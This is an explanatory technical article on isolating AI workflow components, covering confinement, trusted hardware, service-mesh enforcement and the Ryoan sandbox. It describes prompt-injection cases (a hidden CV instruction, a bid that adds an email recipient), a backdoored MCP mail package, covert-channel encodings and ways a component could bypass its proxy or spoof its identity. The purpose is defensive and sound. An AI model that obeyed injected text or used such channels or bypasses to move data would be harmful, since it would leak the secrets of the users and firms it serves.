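# Isolating AI workflows: keeping components to declared connections and protecting the data they exchange

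## What a multi-component AI workflow exposes, and what isolation means

An AI workflow is a set of separately running programs, called components, that pass data to one another to complete a task. At least one component is a machine-learning model. One component may extract text from documents, another may be a large language model, and others may filter the model's output or email it. Some workflows contain agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses which tools to call. Firms often assemble a workflow from several developers' components and run it on a rented cloud machine, so the people whose data passes through it depend on parties who may not know or trust one another. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), and five partner agencies listed both the autonomy and the interconnectedness of agents as sources of new risks. Isolation means restricting each component to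 the data and connections that its own task requires, in a way that still works when the component misbehaves.

### A workflow with three components

Suppose a town council invites bids for a building job. A document reader opens the bids and extracts their text, a language model summarizes it, and a mailer sends the summary to the official in charge. The outside world counts as a fourth node, because the bids arrive from it and the mail goes out to it. Four nodes allow 4 × 3 = 12 one-way connections, of which the task needs four.

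| From | To reader | To model | To mailer | To outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside | declared | blocked | blocked | – |
| Reader | – | declared | blocked | blocked |
| Model | blocked | – | declared | blocked |
| Mailer | blocked | blocked | – | declared |

The declared topology is the written list of permitted connections, and all others are forbidden. Each of the eight blocked connections would create a risk if allowed. If the reader could connect to the outside, it could send every sealed bid to its developer. If it could connect to the mailer, it could skip the summary and mail the bids in full. If the model could call the reader, it could request documents nobody meant it to have.

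A pipeline is a workflow with a fixed order. With *n* components and the outside world, there are *n*(*n* + 1) possible one-way connections, of which the task needs only *n* + 1. That leaves *n*² − 1 to block, which is eight for three components and ninety-nine for ten. Anyone who lists the prohibitions one by one will eventually miss some, which is a good reason to list the permitted connections instead and forbid the rest by default.

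### Three aims that do not imply one another

Besides enforcing the declared topology, people want isolation to block unapproved sinks and to keep intermediate data from anyone who doesn't need it. A sink is any place where data is stored or leaves the workflow, such as a file, a log, a web address or an email. Intermediate data is whatever one component hands to the next, which here means the extracted text and the summary. The mailer needs the summary but not the full bids, and the company that runs the machine needs neither.

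Encryption can protect data on a link without controlling where the data goes next. If the reader encrypts the text it sends to the model, nobody listening on the network can read it. But the model has to decrypt the text to summarise it, and the encryption then has no effect on what the model writes or where the summary goes. *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003) describes the same gap in other standard defences. Access control determines which programs may open a file, but not what they do with its contents. A firewall in practice has to let some traffic through, and it does not check whether that traffic gives away a secret.

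A cloud machine could enforce the council's four connections perfectly and its operator could still read the bids out of memory. If hardware hid that memory from the operator, a component could still post the bids to a public website. The table is also too broad, because "outside" in it means the whole internet, while the mailer needs only one mail server. The declaration therefore has to be backed by an egress allowlist, a list of the outside addresses a component may contact, with all others blocked.

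Even an allowlist can miss a leak, as a case from September 2025 suggests. Someone impersonating the mail company Postmark published a package named postmark-mcp on npm, a public software registry. The package let AI assistants send email through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting assistants to tools. Postmark, which was not involved, stated that the impostor built trust over 15 versions and then put a backdoor into version 1.0.16. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), the backdoor was a single added line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to the attacker's server. Koi, the security company that discovered it, said the assistant could not detect the extra recipient because it received only a report of success.

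A tool like this stays within the declared topology, since a mailer is supposed to connect to the outside. An allowlist that named only the mail service would probably have let the copies through too, because a blind copy is a field inside a message and opens no new connection. Catching the copies would have required a rule about recipients.

### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) named the difficulty of controlling a program that already holds the data. It describes a customer who hands data to a service that somebody else wrote. Designers already knew how to stop the service from opening files the customer had not given it access to, but the service could still do its job badly or pass the customer's input to its owner. The customer can see wrong outputs and complain, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

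Refusing access keeps intruders out, but it doesn't work for a service that needs the data to do its job. Confinement therefore has to control everything the service can affect once it has the data, and it has to do so for any program. Lampson's standard was that "any program, if confined, will be unable to leak data", even if a misbehaving program gets stuck trying to escape.

Lampson listed ways a service can leak a caller's data to the service's owner. A service with memory can keep the data until its owner next calls it. It can write the data to a file or send it in a message. It can encode the data in the bill, which the owner must receive. If the system blocks writing to a file while another program is reading it, a service that may only read can open a file to signal a 1 and close it to signal a 0. The owner's program detects the signal by trying to open the same file for writing.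 A service can also vary its load on the machine while another program times its own progress. This signal is noisy, but a suitable code gets the message through, however slowly, as long as the load has any effect on the machine's performance.

These leaks use three kinds of channel. Storage channels are places that one program can write to and another can read. Legitimate channels, such as the bill, are meant to carry some information but can carry more than they should. Covert channels are not meant to carry information, but a program can misuse them to do so. The standard example is the load on the machine.

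Under Lampson's rules, a confined program must keep nothing from one call to the next. Forbidding it to call any other program would then be enough to confine it, but this is impractical because even ordinary requests to the operating system can leak. Lampson relaxed the ban with a rule of transitivity, which requires any program that a confined program calls to be confined too, unless the customer trusts it. The customer must also determine what goes into the bill and the covert channels. For instance, the customer could work out the bill from published prices, and the service could refuse the job. The system must then make the program's visible behaviour match what the customer specified, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk traffic. Where this takes too many resources, a customer who can accept some leakage can settle for a limit on how many bits the covert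 channels carry.

Because confinement is transitive, if the model in the council's workflow runs confined, the mailer it feeds must be either confined or trusted. A mailer that has to reach the outside cannot be wholly confined, so the council must place some trust in the mailer or in something that checks its traffic. The summary is also a legitimate channel, like the bill. Lampson thought that restricting the form of the bill could reduce the leak through it to a few bits or tens of bits. A summary restricted that tightly would no longer be a summary, and three hundred words leave ample room for a rival's price.

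### Who the adversary may be

Sabelfeld and Myers point out that a claim of confidentiality holds only relative to a model of what attackers can observe. The possible attackers in an AI workflow differ a good deal in what they can observe and do.

The least dramatic case is a careless component. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to debug an application and email a report to a teammate. The report includes sensitive data, although every action the agent took matched what the user wanted. The paper proposes a form of label tracking, which marks sensitive data when the agent reads it and blocks any tool call that would carry it to an unauthorised destination. A malicious component, such as the false Postmark tool, may also appear to do only what the user wanted.

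An uncompromised component can also be misled by its input. In prompt injection, a model follows text in the data it reads as if it were an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the candidate. SQL injection, an older attack in which input to a web form runs as a database command, can be fully prevented because a database engine can keep commands and data separate. A language model has no such separation because it predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, whoever wrote it.

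David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a full remedy, and advises builders to rely on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. One rule of thumb in the post is that a model reading a party's text should have no more privileges than that party. For the council, this means a model reading bids should have no more privileges than a bidder. Training the model to resist injection is an unreliable substitute for these limits. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a bigger collection of attacks may repeat the same one many times.

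The cloud operator differs from other adversaries because it controls the layer beneath every component, including the hypervisor, the software that runs several virtual machines on one physical computer. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) ranks four classes of attacker from weakest to strongest: an outsider who can only craft inputs and watch outputs, another customer on the same hardware, the infrastructure operator, and a compromised agent inside the workflow. Sharing hardware can be enough to expose a customer's data. The survey cites the LeftoverLocals vulnerabilities, in which data left in shared graphics-processor memory let one customer reconstruct another's whole conversation with a model.

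Several of these may also work together. *Sharing is caring* (Al Sadi, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that any component may try to leak data, and may collude with the cloud provider to do it. Collusion defeats defences that look sound against either party alone. For example, a reader with no network connection can copy the bids into memory that it shares with the host machine, where the operator can collect them without seeing into the reader's private memory.

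### The parts that isolation is built from

A container gives a program its own restricted view of a machine's files, processes and network, but the program still shares the operating system's kernel with everything else on that machine. Containers keep components apart with little overhead. They don't protect components from the operator, since whoever controls the kernel can see inside every container.

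A proxy is a program that relays traffic between two others and can refuse to pass it on. A gateway is a proxy that all traffic to and from the outside must pass through. It can enforce its rules only if the components have no way around it and its own code is correct.

That last requirement puts the gateway in the trusted computing base (TCB), which is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the security guarantee to hold. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, counts the hardware, the host's operating system, the hypervisor and the customer's own software in the TCB of an ordinary cloud service. A fault in any privileged part of the TCB can compromise all of it, so designers try to keep it small.

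A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a hardware-protected area that takes the operator's software out of the TCB. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) defines it by the assurance that unauthorised parties cannot view data in use or alter the data or code. These parties may include the hypervisor, the administrators and the machine's owner. The processor decrypts data as it reads it from memory, works on it in isolation, and encrypts the result before writing it back. A confidential virtual machine is a whole virtual machine inside a TEE.

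ANSSI does not consider the technology secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks, partly because of side channels. A side channel is an unintended signal from which an observer infers a secret, as when a chip draws more power for a 1 in a secret key than for a 0. A covert channel, unlike a side channel, requires a program that deliberately sends information. The guarantee also applies only inside the TEE. Forough and colleagues note that protected memory does not stop a prompt-injected agent from leaking its data through its own outputs and tool calls.

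Attestation lets a remote party check what is running in a TEE before entrusting it with anything. The hardware produces a signed report containing details of the processor and a hash of the code, a short fingerprint that changes if the code does. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, calls the machine under examination the Attester and its report Evidence. A Verifier appraises the Evidence against a policy, and a Relying Party acts on the result. The council, as Relying Party, could keep the bids encrypted and release the key only after the Verifier confirmed that the expected reader was running in a genuine TEE.

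Attestation establishes only the identity of code. ANSSI warns that the attestation report does not cover memory added after start-up. Forough and colleagues observe that if someone poisons a model's weights during training, the model will still pass attestation and run with those weights. This is a serious limit for models whose possible behaviour nobody can read from their weights.

### Five boundaries

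*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts research on agent safety by the boundary at which isolation first fails.

| Boundary | While isolation holds | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| User–agent | A user's words remain a request or task data | The words override the system's own instructions |
| Agent–tool | Tools extend what the agent can do | A tool's description or output takes over what the agent decides |
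| Agent–execution | A check can stop a decision before it takes effect | The model's output becomes action unchecked |
| Agent–agent | One agent's message is a limited contribution | Other agents treat the message as trusted reasoning |
| System–environment | Web pages, emails and documents remain observations | Their text gains the force of a command |

Workflows need data to cross these boundaries, so Jing and colleagues count a transfer as a violation only if it exceeds the contract for its interface. The contract for interface *i*, Γᵢ = (Tᵢ, Aᵢ, Cᵢ, Sᵢ), sets the trust, authority, capability and state that a transfer may have. When one violation leads to others, they treat the boundary where the first occurred as primary and the later violations as propagation.

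Suppose a bidder hides an instruction in a bid, telling the model to add the bidder's own address to the recipients, and the model follows it. The primary boundary is system–environment, because the failure began when the model treated text from an outside document as an instruction. The mailer propagated the failure by sending to the added address, even though all the data moved along declared connections. If the mailer had added the address by itself, the failure would have begun at the agent–tool boundary.

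Enforcing a declared topology helps most at the agent–tool, agent–execution and agent–agent boundaries, where a control outside the model can inspect or refuse a transfer. At the user–agent and system–environment boundaries, failures happen in how the model handles text, so isolation can only limit what a misled model does next. The scheme does not cover the cloud operator, who can read the machine's memory without crossing any of the five interfaces. Forough and colleagues, whose analysis starts from the threat of such an operator, judged several of the hardware protections mature enough for targeted use, but found no established framework that combines them into end-to-end protection for agents.

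## Enforcing a declared workflow with a service mesh: the film-production prototype

Large web applications often consist of many small programs, called microservices, that exchange requests over a network. The software that manages those requests can also restrict the programs to declared connections. Miller, Mérindol and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Towards Secure and Leak-Free Workflows Using Microservice Isolation* on a workflow without AI, using ordinary cloud software and no protected hardware.

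The example is a film in post-production. The owner of the footage hires separate companies for special effects, colour, sound, and high dynamic range (HDR), a picture format with a wider range from dark to bright. The effects company works first and sends its output to the colour and sound companies. The colour company passes its result to the HDR company, and the HDR and sound companies return theirs to the owner. The owner wants the footage to go nowhere else, and the contractors don't want the owner or each other to learn their tools and methods.

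Miller and colleagues assume that the companies are trustworthy but that people and programs inside them may not be. A component here can be an automatic service or one employee's working environment, and any component may try to leak the film.

### A proxy and a policy engine for every component

Each component runs in its own container. Kubernetes, a program that starts and stops containers across many machines, groups containers into pods, and the containers in a pod share one network connection. Every pod in the prototype has three containers. One runs the contractor's program, and the other two are helper containers, called sidecars. One sidecar runs Envoy, a proxy, and the other runs Open Policy Agent (OPA), a policy engine that checks the details of a request against a set of rules and returns "allow" or "deny". Istio, a service mesh, configures all the proxies from one central controller.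 The film's owner runs that controller and the store from which each policy engine regularly fetches its rules.

Suppose an effects component has finished a scene and sends it to the colour company. Its program makes an ordinary, unencrypted web request, which the pod's network settings redirect to the pod's own proxy. The proxy sends the details to the policy engine. If the engine returns "deny", the proxy blocks the request and sends the program an error. If it returns "allow", the proxy connects to the proxy in the colour pod by mutual TLS, which encrypts the connection and requires each end to prove its identity with a certificate. The colour company's proxy decrypts the request and passes it to the program there, and the reply returns the same way.

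Without the policy engine, any component in the mesh could send requests to any other. Mutual TLS would encrypt film sent directly from the effects company to the HDR company, but would not block it. The certificates depend on a chain of trust in which Istio issues them based on identities that Kubernetes supplies, and Kubernetes relies on the cloud platform.

Components could also exchange data through a shared disk, so each has its own encrypted storage. The owner keeps all the storage keys in one place, and Miller and colleagues concede that the encryption does little against a skilled attacker who gains access to them. When a component finishes its tasks, the system destroys its pod and whatever the program still held in memory. Lampson's rule that a confined program must keep nothing between calls has a similar purpose.

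### One permission for each arrow

A rule in this system specifies whether an identity may perform an operation on a resource, given attributes such as the date. The film workflow has seven identities, because the effects company divides its work among three components. The only operation is writing, and the only resource is the path "/data" at the receiving component. To derive the policy, the researchers numbered the arrows in the workflow graph and wrote one permission for each. For example, the arrow from colour to HDR becomes a permission for colour to write to "/data" at HDR. A line at the top of the policy sets the default to "deny", so any connection without an arrow is forbidden.

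The graph has eight arrows. For the prototype, the researchers also attached conditions to some of them, based on the hour of the day or the sender's length of service.

| Arrow | Sender | Receiver | Condition in the printed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Owner | Effects 1 | none |
| 2 | Effects 1 | Effects 2 | none |
| 3 | Effects 1 | Effects 3 | none |
| 4 | Effects 2 | Colour | tenure above 10, or hour from 8 to 17 |
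| 5 | Effects 3 | Sound | tenure above 10, or hour from 8 to 17 |
| 6 | Colour | HDR | hour at most 8 and at least 17 |
| 7 | HDR | Owner | hour from 8 to 17 |
| 8 | Sound | Owner | hour at most 8 and at least 17 |

Components write data with POST web requests. The policy denies all GET requests, which fetch data, so data moves only when the component that holds it sends it. Nobody can pull footage out of another company's pod.

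### Trying every request

The researchers built the workflow on Google's cloud, with a separate cluster of machines for the owner and for each contractor, and sent arbitrary data through it in place of a film. They then tried every request that one component could make to another. With *N* components and *M* types of request, there are *N*(*N* − 1)*M* possible requests, so seven components and two types (GET and POST) give 7 × 6 × 2 = 84. The policy permits eight, all POSTs, so the other 76 (42 GETs and 34 POSTs) should fail.

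For each attempt, Miller and colleagues recorded the traffic at every network interface in the workflow. Each component has an internal interface for traffic within the pod and an external one for traffic between pods. That makes 2*N* recordings per attempt, and *N*(*N* − 1)*M*(2*N*) = 84 × 14 = 1,176 in all. They checked the sender's and receiver's internal interfaces for the right request and a response that matched the policy, and the external interfaces for encryption. The other ten recordings came from the five components not involved in the exchange, and should have contained no trace of it. They found that the proxies encrypted the traffic between pods and that the deployment enforced the policy.

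Trying every request is a much better test than trying a few forbidden ones, and it takes little work for a workflow this size. The work grows with the cube of the number of components, so twenty components would need 30,400 recordings, though a program can make and check them.

However, all 84 requests run between declared components, so none goes to an address outside the workflow, where the owner most fears the film will end up. The researchers' tool also derived the expected results from the rules in the OPA configuration and checked the deployment against them, so the test would pass even if the owner wrote the wrong rule, as long as the system enforced it faithfully.

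The printed policy has a mistake of this kind. According to Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language*, every line of a rule must be true for the rule to apply. The rules for colour and sound require the hour to be at most 8 and also at least 17. No hour satisfies both conditions, so the colour company could never send its work to the HDR company, and the film would never be finished. The journal version, *Securing Workflows Using Microservices and Metagraphs* (2021), gives the condition as before 8 or after 17. The rules that ran were probably not the printed ones, since the researchers timed requests on all eight connections. This mistake would have been noticed quickly because it blocks work, but one that opened a connection could go unnoticed for a long time.

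*Verification of Cloud Security Policies* (2021), by the same four researchers, addresses this problem. Their method converts both the owner's specification and the deployed rules into metagraphs, which are graphs whose arrows connect sets of items and can carry conditions. A program then matches the arrows of the two metagraphs, and any unmatched arrow marks an error. An "or" in a condition becomes two separate arrows, so the faulty colour rule, with both conditions on a single arrow, should fail to match. To test the method's speed, the researchers generated 300 random specifications and 27,000 implementations, some with up to 40% of their conditions altered. Comparison time depended mainly on the number of arrows and hardly at all on the number of errors. The method catches errors in translating the specification into rules, but it can't tell whether the owner specified the wrong workflow.

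### What the policy engine costs

Pods took an average of 7.87 seconds to start with the policy engine, about a third longer than the 5.93 seconds they took without it. This delay occurs once per pod. The delay added to each request depends on the number of rules, so the researchers timed requests with no engine, with an engine that allowed everything, with the workflow's own policy, and with that policy plus 100 or 1,000 extra rules. Within one cloud region, the average request took 4.9 milliseconds with no engine and 13.6 milliseconds with 1,000 extra rules. Enforcing the workflow's own policy took no measurably longer than allowing everything.

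The number of rules explained only 7% of the variation in request time between distant regions, compared with 65% within a region, because long-distance requests are slower and more variable anyway. These figures cover only the OPA engine, since the comparison removed it and left the rest of the mesh in place. A language model often takes several seconds to write a summary, so a delay of nine milliseconds per message would matter little in most AI workflows.

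### A component that goes around its proxy

Miller and colleagues argue that a malicious component cannot leak data outside the workflow because its proxy intercepts every request. Istio's documentation does not support this for sidecars. According to Istio's *Security Best Practices*, a pod redirects only TCP traffic, which includes ordinary web requests, to the proxy. It does not redirect UDP or ICMP, which can also carry data. The program and its proxy also share a network and process space, so a hostile program may be able to delete the redirection rules or replace the proxy. Istio's *Security Model* advises operators to assume that anyone who has compromised a program has also compromised its sidecar.

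A program still cannot bypass the proxy in another pod. If a rogue effects component disabled its own proxy and sent footage to the HDR company, the HDR company's proxy could still block it. But the component could also send the footage to a server on the internet that has no such proxy. The prototype is therefore much better at blocking undeclared connections between components than at preventing a component from leaking data to the outside.

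Even the check at the receiving end needs a reliable way to identify the sender. In the printed policy, OPA takes the sender's name from a request header and discards the accompanying password. Unless something outside the printed rules checked the password, the rogue effects component could write "color" in the header and gain the colour company's permissions. Taking the name from the certificate would have prevented this, because the sender could not invent that name.

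Istio's remedy for outbound leaks is to route outgoing traffic through a gateway and block every other exit with Kubernetes network rules. The film prototype does neither. Istio's newer "ambient" mode runs the proxy outside the pod, so the program cannot tamper with it.

In July 2024, SC Media's *SAP AI Core flaws show risks of training AI in shared environments* reported that the security company Wiz had bypassed the Istio restrictions on SAP AI Core, a service on which customers run their own models, and reached SAP's internal network. The flaws Wiz found could have exposed other customers' data, and SAP fixed them before Wiz published. The Wiz researchers thought AI services were especially prone to such failures because running a customer's model amounts to running arbitrary code.

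### Permitted messages with the wrong contents

The film's rules don't restrict what a message contains. The rule that lets effects send data to sound allows any data, so an effects component could send the sound company the whole picture when the company needs only the audio, or hide one scene inside another. *SafeNom* (2026), which proposes data-aware rules for microservices, points out that existing tools can limit which services communicate and in what order but cannot relate data values across a whole chain of calls.

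The gap matters more with language models, because an injected instruction is just text in an ordinary request. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) notes that Envoy bases its decisions on fixed fields in a request's header, while the prompt or tool call may be in the body. If a bidder hid an instruction to the council's model in a bid, the proxies would deliver it like any other bid.

Engineers have nonetheless adopted the same parts for AI traffic. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company gateway for language models from several vendors, with Envoy as the proxy and OPA as the policy engine. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) proposes a sidecar beside each agent that checks simple requests against fixed rules and checks the meaning of the others. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a mesh for agents and says enforcement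 is complete only if every relevant access to tools, data, other agents and outside services passes through the mesh. That is hard to arrange because, as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) observes, one action by an agent may affect several tools, other agents and external services.

### Checks at prompts, tools, data and context

Miller and colleagues put their checks on the network, while *Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) puts them inside the agent software. Its enforcement points are code that checks an operation before it runs, and they sit at four boundaries: the prompts that carry instructions to the model, the tools it calls, the data it reads from outside, and the context (the stored record of the session). An enforcement point is usually a library in the same process as the agent software, but it can also be a sidecar.

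Every component, down to the individual tool, first registers and receives its own pair of cryptographic keys. When a component calls a tool, it signs the call:

MAC = Sign(*K*, Args ‖ Policy)

Here *K* is the caller's key, Args are the arguments of the call, and Policy identifies the rules that govern it. The signature covers both Args and Policy, so nobody can alter the arguments or substitute a looser policy in transit. The enforcement point at the tool verifies the signature, confirms the policy and then evaluates the call against it. When the tool has finished, it signs the result.

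A policy has three parts: the resources it allows (*R*), the resources it denies (*D*) and further constraints (*C*). Two policies that apply to the same call combine as

*P*₁ ∩ *P*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *D*₁ ∪ *D*₂, the stricter of *C*₁ and *C*₂).

A resource stays available only if both policies allow it, so adding a policy can only narrow what a component may do. If the company denies all access to credential files, no department can restore it. A missing policy adds no restriction, whereas the film prototype denies anything that no rule allows.

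The constraints can also enforce the order of steps. Rajagopalan and Rao describe an email tool that refuses to run until it receives signed proof that the report is complete, and a report tool that requires signed proof that the analysis is complete. They call these proofs attestations, but unlike hardware attestations, these certify that a step took place. The film policy doesn't track earlier steps, so it allows the colour company to write to the HDR company before the colour company has received anything.

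Rajagopalan and Rao tested the system on 174 cases. It blocked every attack and no legitimate operation. The cases come from 18 variants of 11 attack patterns, repeated across different agent frameworks, so there are fewer distinct attacks than cases. Rajagopalan and Rao also claim that the system protects against nine of the ten main risks for language-model applications on a list kept by OWASP, a software-security foundation. The system's protection against data poisoning does not extend to training data. Checks on a local tool call took less than a millisecond, but an optional check by a language model added 150 to 500 milliseconds.

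The tests included imitations of two real attacks, one on OpenAI's Atlas browser and one on GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol. In both, hidden text caused a model to try to send out credentials. The enforcement points did not stop the model from following the text, but file rules blocked access to the credentials, and in the Atlas case network rules also restricted where data could be sent. Someone had to write these rules beforehand, a task Rajagopalan and Rao leave to the user. Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, whose software implements the design.

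The paper's proofs depend on three assumptions: that nobody can forge a signature without the key, that the central services holding the keys and policies are trustworthy, and that the enforcement code runs correctly and cannot be bypassed. The third is the most demanding, because an enforcement library inside the agent's own process is at least as exposed to a hostile program as a sidecar. Rajagopalan and Rao treat tampering with the library as equivalent to compromising the operating system and leave it out of scope, and Istio sets a similar boundary. They add that the receiving end would still verify the call, but an outside server does no such verification.

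The fake Postmark tool would probably have gotten past these checks as well. The enforcement point checks the arguments sent to the mail tool, but the backdoor added its blind copy later, inside the tool. A register of approved tools would have helped only if the person approving version 1.0.16 had noticed one new line of code.

### The price of removing trust

Rajagopalan and Rao treat protection from the machine's operator as a separate, complementary problem. The film prototype also relies on the operator being trustworthy, since nothing in it hides the film from the cloud company while the contractors work. Miller and colleagues say that removing this reliance would require trusted execution environments. In an appendix, they consider what would happen if the owner and the contractors also stopped trusting each other.

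An owner who distrusts the effects company cannot tell whether the company is running the secure pods. The company holds the keys for its own connections, so it could copy the incoming footage to another machine and decrypt it there. The company also will not give its software to the owner, who might copy it. Giving both the footage and the software to a third party would require both sides to trust that party.

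The appendix therefore proposes a "Box of Trust", a sealed computer with its own screens on which the contractor's staff do the work. The owner sends encrypted footage to the box. The box holds the keys, and it destroys both the keys and the data if anyone tries to open it. The contractor loads its software into the box, and the owner never sees how the software works. Someone must still verify that this software cannot leak the film, which the researchers call an open research problem. The boxes could be very expensive, and the contractor could no longer choose its own equipment.

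Lighter boxes could send the heavy computing to a cloud, but the cloud would then need protection too. Splitting the work among many machines would keep any one of them from having the whole film, as long as at least two thirds of them were honest. Fully homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, would hide the footage, but it is very slow and could still reveal the contractor's methods. Protected hardware was also limited at the time. An enclave, the protected area in Intel's SGX processors, had 128 mebibytes of memory, of which programs could use about 93, and the processor had to encrypt anything it moved out to make room. Even with this protection, an employee could film the screen.

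Miller and colleagues concluded that the trade-off was "not efficient and even unrealistic", and continued to trust the companies. Much of the inefficiency arises because people have to see the picture while they edit a film. Document readers and language models don't need a screen, and research systems such as Ryoan and MICA use protected hardware to shield such programs' data from the operator.

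## Ryoan: confining untrusted modules that process secret data

Anyone who sends genetic data to a testing company relies on software they cannot inspect, running on a machine they do not control. The company keeps the software secret because it is valuable. If the company also owns the machine, it can read the memory too. *Ryoan* (Hunt, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) lets a provider's private code process a user's secret data while preventing the code from passing that data to anyone else.

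Service providers supply Ryoan's components, called modules, as compiled programs. Each party trusts its own code and machines but no other party's, and all of them have to trust Ryoan and Intel's SGX enclaves. Ryoan does not stop a module from failing to do its work or leaking its own provider's secrets.

### Why an enclave is not enough

An enclave's encrypted memory is enough to protect a program the user trusts, but it does not stop an untrustworthy program from leaking secret data. Code inside an enclave can still write to ordinary memory outside it and make system calls, which are requests to the operating system for operations such as reading a file or sending a message.

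Ryoan places a sandbox inside each enclave, between the module and everything else. The sandbox is Native Client, which Google developed to run compiled programs safely in a web browser. Before a module starts, Native Client disassembles its machine code and checks that it follows a strict format, which keeps every memory access within the module's own region and sends every system call to the sandbox. Ryoan also forbids the module from using SGX instructions or generating new code after the check.

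The sandbox also lets the provider keep its code private. The hardware attests that an enclave is running Ryoan, whose code anyone can audit. Ryoan then checks the provider's signature on the module. The user learns who signed the module without seeing how it works, and relies on the sandbox to confine it.

### Building the topology before any data arrives

The user writes the declared topology or approves someone else's. It must be a directed acyclic graph, meaning its links run one way and never form a loop.

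She sends this specification to an initial enclave, the master, which runs standard code supplied with Ryoan. The master has the operating system start one enclave for each module, on one or more machines. The master checks each enclave's attestation to confirm that it is running a genuine Ryoan sandbox, and each sandbox checks that its module matches the specification. Neighbouring enclaves then agree on encryption keys, which took 1.78 milliseconds per pair on the test machine. Once the links are in place, the master forwards the attestations to the user, who compares them with her specification. She waits until this check is done before opening encrypted connections to the first and last enclaves and sending her data.

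The operating system that starts the enclaves may be hostile, but the attestations would not match if it started something else. The owner in the film prototype could not check the contractors' machines this way.

A module can use files and the network freely while it starts up, because it has not yet received anyone else's secrets. A virus scanner, for example, can load its database at this stage. The module then signals that it is ready for input, and the restrictions begin when the input arrives.

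### System calls and message lengths as signals

A module that can make system calls has a covert channel to the machine's operator. Encrypting the data in each call does not close the channel, because the operator can still see the number and size of the calls. In their conference slides, Hunt and colleagues give the example of a module that writes 8 bytes to signal a 0 and 16 bytes to signal a 1, so seven writes can send 0101110.

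Suppose a health service predicts whether a user is at high risk of each of 20 diseases, the number in one of the case studies. The predictions amount to 20 bits, so a module could reveal all of them with 20 writes. It could also encode them in the number of calls it makes. Reading one file between 0 and 1,023 times conveys 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and doing the same with a second file conveys the other 10.

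The length of a single reply could also carry all 20 bits, because the module could add between 0 and 1,048,575 extra bytes, giving 2²⁰ possible lengths. If it adds 2ⁱ⁻¹ bytes for each high-risk disease *i*, a user at high risk of only the third and fifth diseases gets 2² + 2⁴ = 20 extra bytes. The operator can subtract the usual length and recover the bits without decrypting anything. In general, an observer who can distinguish *L* outcomes learns up to log₂ *L* bits each time. A program that isn't malicious also leaks information this way if it writes longer reports for sicker people.

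Ryoan closes the system-call channel by handling the module's requests inside the enclave. After the input arrives, the module cannot call the operating system. The sandbox gives it an in-memory file system with copies of the files it loaded earlier and room for temporary ones. When the module requests more memory, the sandbox supplies it from a pool whose size was fixed beforehand. Everything has to fit in memory, because fetching part of a database from disk would show the operator which part the module needed. The sandbox itself still needs the operating system for some things, so it checks the results, for example by making sure that an address returned for new memory does not overlap memory already in use.

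The specification sets the output size as a fixed polynomial function of the input size. For an input of *n* bytes, the slides suggest *n* bytes plus one bit for a virus scanner and 2*n* bytes for a translator. A 1,000-byte French text would then always produce 2,000 bytes of output. If the English translation were 1,300 bytes, Ryoan would add 700 bytes of padding, which the next sandbox removes. If it were 2,400 bytes, Ryoan would cut off the last 400. Because the output length depends only on the input length, it reveals nothing about the contents.

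Ryoan also reads the whole input before the module starts and sends the finished output along every outgoing link in the specification, so a module cannot leak information through how much of its input it reads or which neighbour it sends a message to. The length of the user's own input stays visible unless the user pads it.

### Each input only once

A module that remembered one user's data could later reveal it to another user who was working with the provider. Lampson's rule against keeping anything between calls addresses the same leak. Ryoan prevents a confined module from writing to persistent storage. After each request, it either destroys the module or restores the module's memory to its state before any secret arrived.

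Restarting a module for each input can be slow. The virus scanner ClamAV took about 25 seconds to load its database and 0.12 seconds to scan an email, so reloading the database for 250 emails would take more than an hour and forty minutes. Ryoan instead saves a copy of the module's memory after startup, tracks which pages the module changes, and restores only those. Each restoration took less than 10 milliseconds.

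Processing each input only once also limits how much a module can leak through its running time, which the module controls and the operator can measure. Ryoan does not close this leak. If the sandbox rounded the running time up to one of eight fixed durations, the module could still signal three bits per request, and would need seven runs on the same data to reveal 20 predictions. Ryoan makes such repetition difficult. The topology has no loops that could return data to a module, and if a connection breaks, Ryoan sets up all the encrypted connections again so that the operator cannot replay an old message.

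A user can still undo this protection by submitting the same data repeatedly, because a malicious module with access to random numbers could leak a different part of the input each time. Ryoan therefore lets users deny modules randomness. Processing several inputs between resets has a similar risk. For example, an email filter that handled a batch together could find a password in one message and signal it gradually while processing the others.

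### Labels that carry confinement downstream

Ryoan uses labels to determine when to confine a module. A label is a set of tags, each identifying a party whose secrets the data may contain. When a module with label *M* reads data with label *D*, the module, the data and the module's output all get the label *M* ∪ *D*. A module can add or remove only its own provider's tag. If its label includes anyone else's tag, Ryoan confines it.

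Hunt and colleagues give the example of a user, Alice, who sends her data to the genetics company 23andMe, which hands part of the work to Amazon's machine-learning service.

| Stage | Label on the data |
|---|---|
| Alice's data enters | {Alice} |
| 23andMe's first module extracts health features and adds its tag | {Alice, 23andMe} |
| Amazon's module makes predictions, adding and then removing its own tag | {Alice, 23andMe} |
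| 23andMe's second module checks the predictions and removes its tag | {Alice} |
| Ryoan delivers the result to Alice and removes her tag | none |

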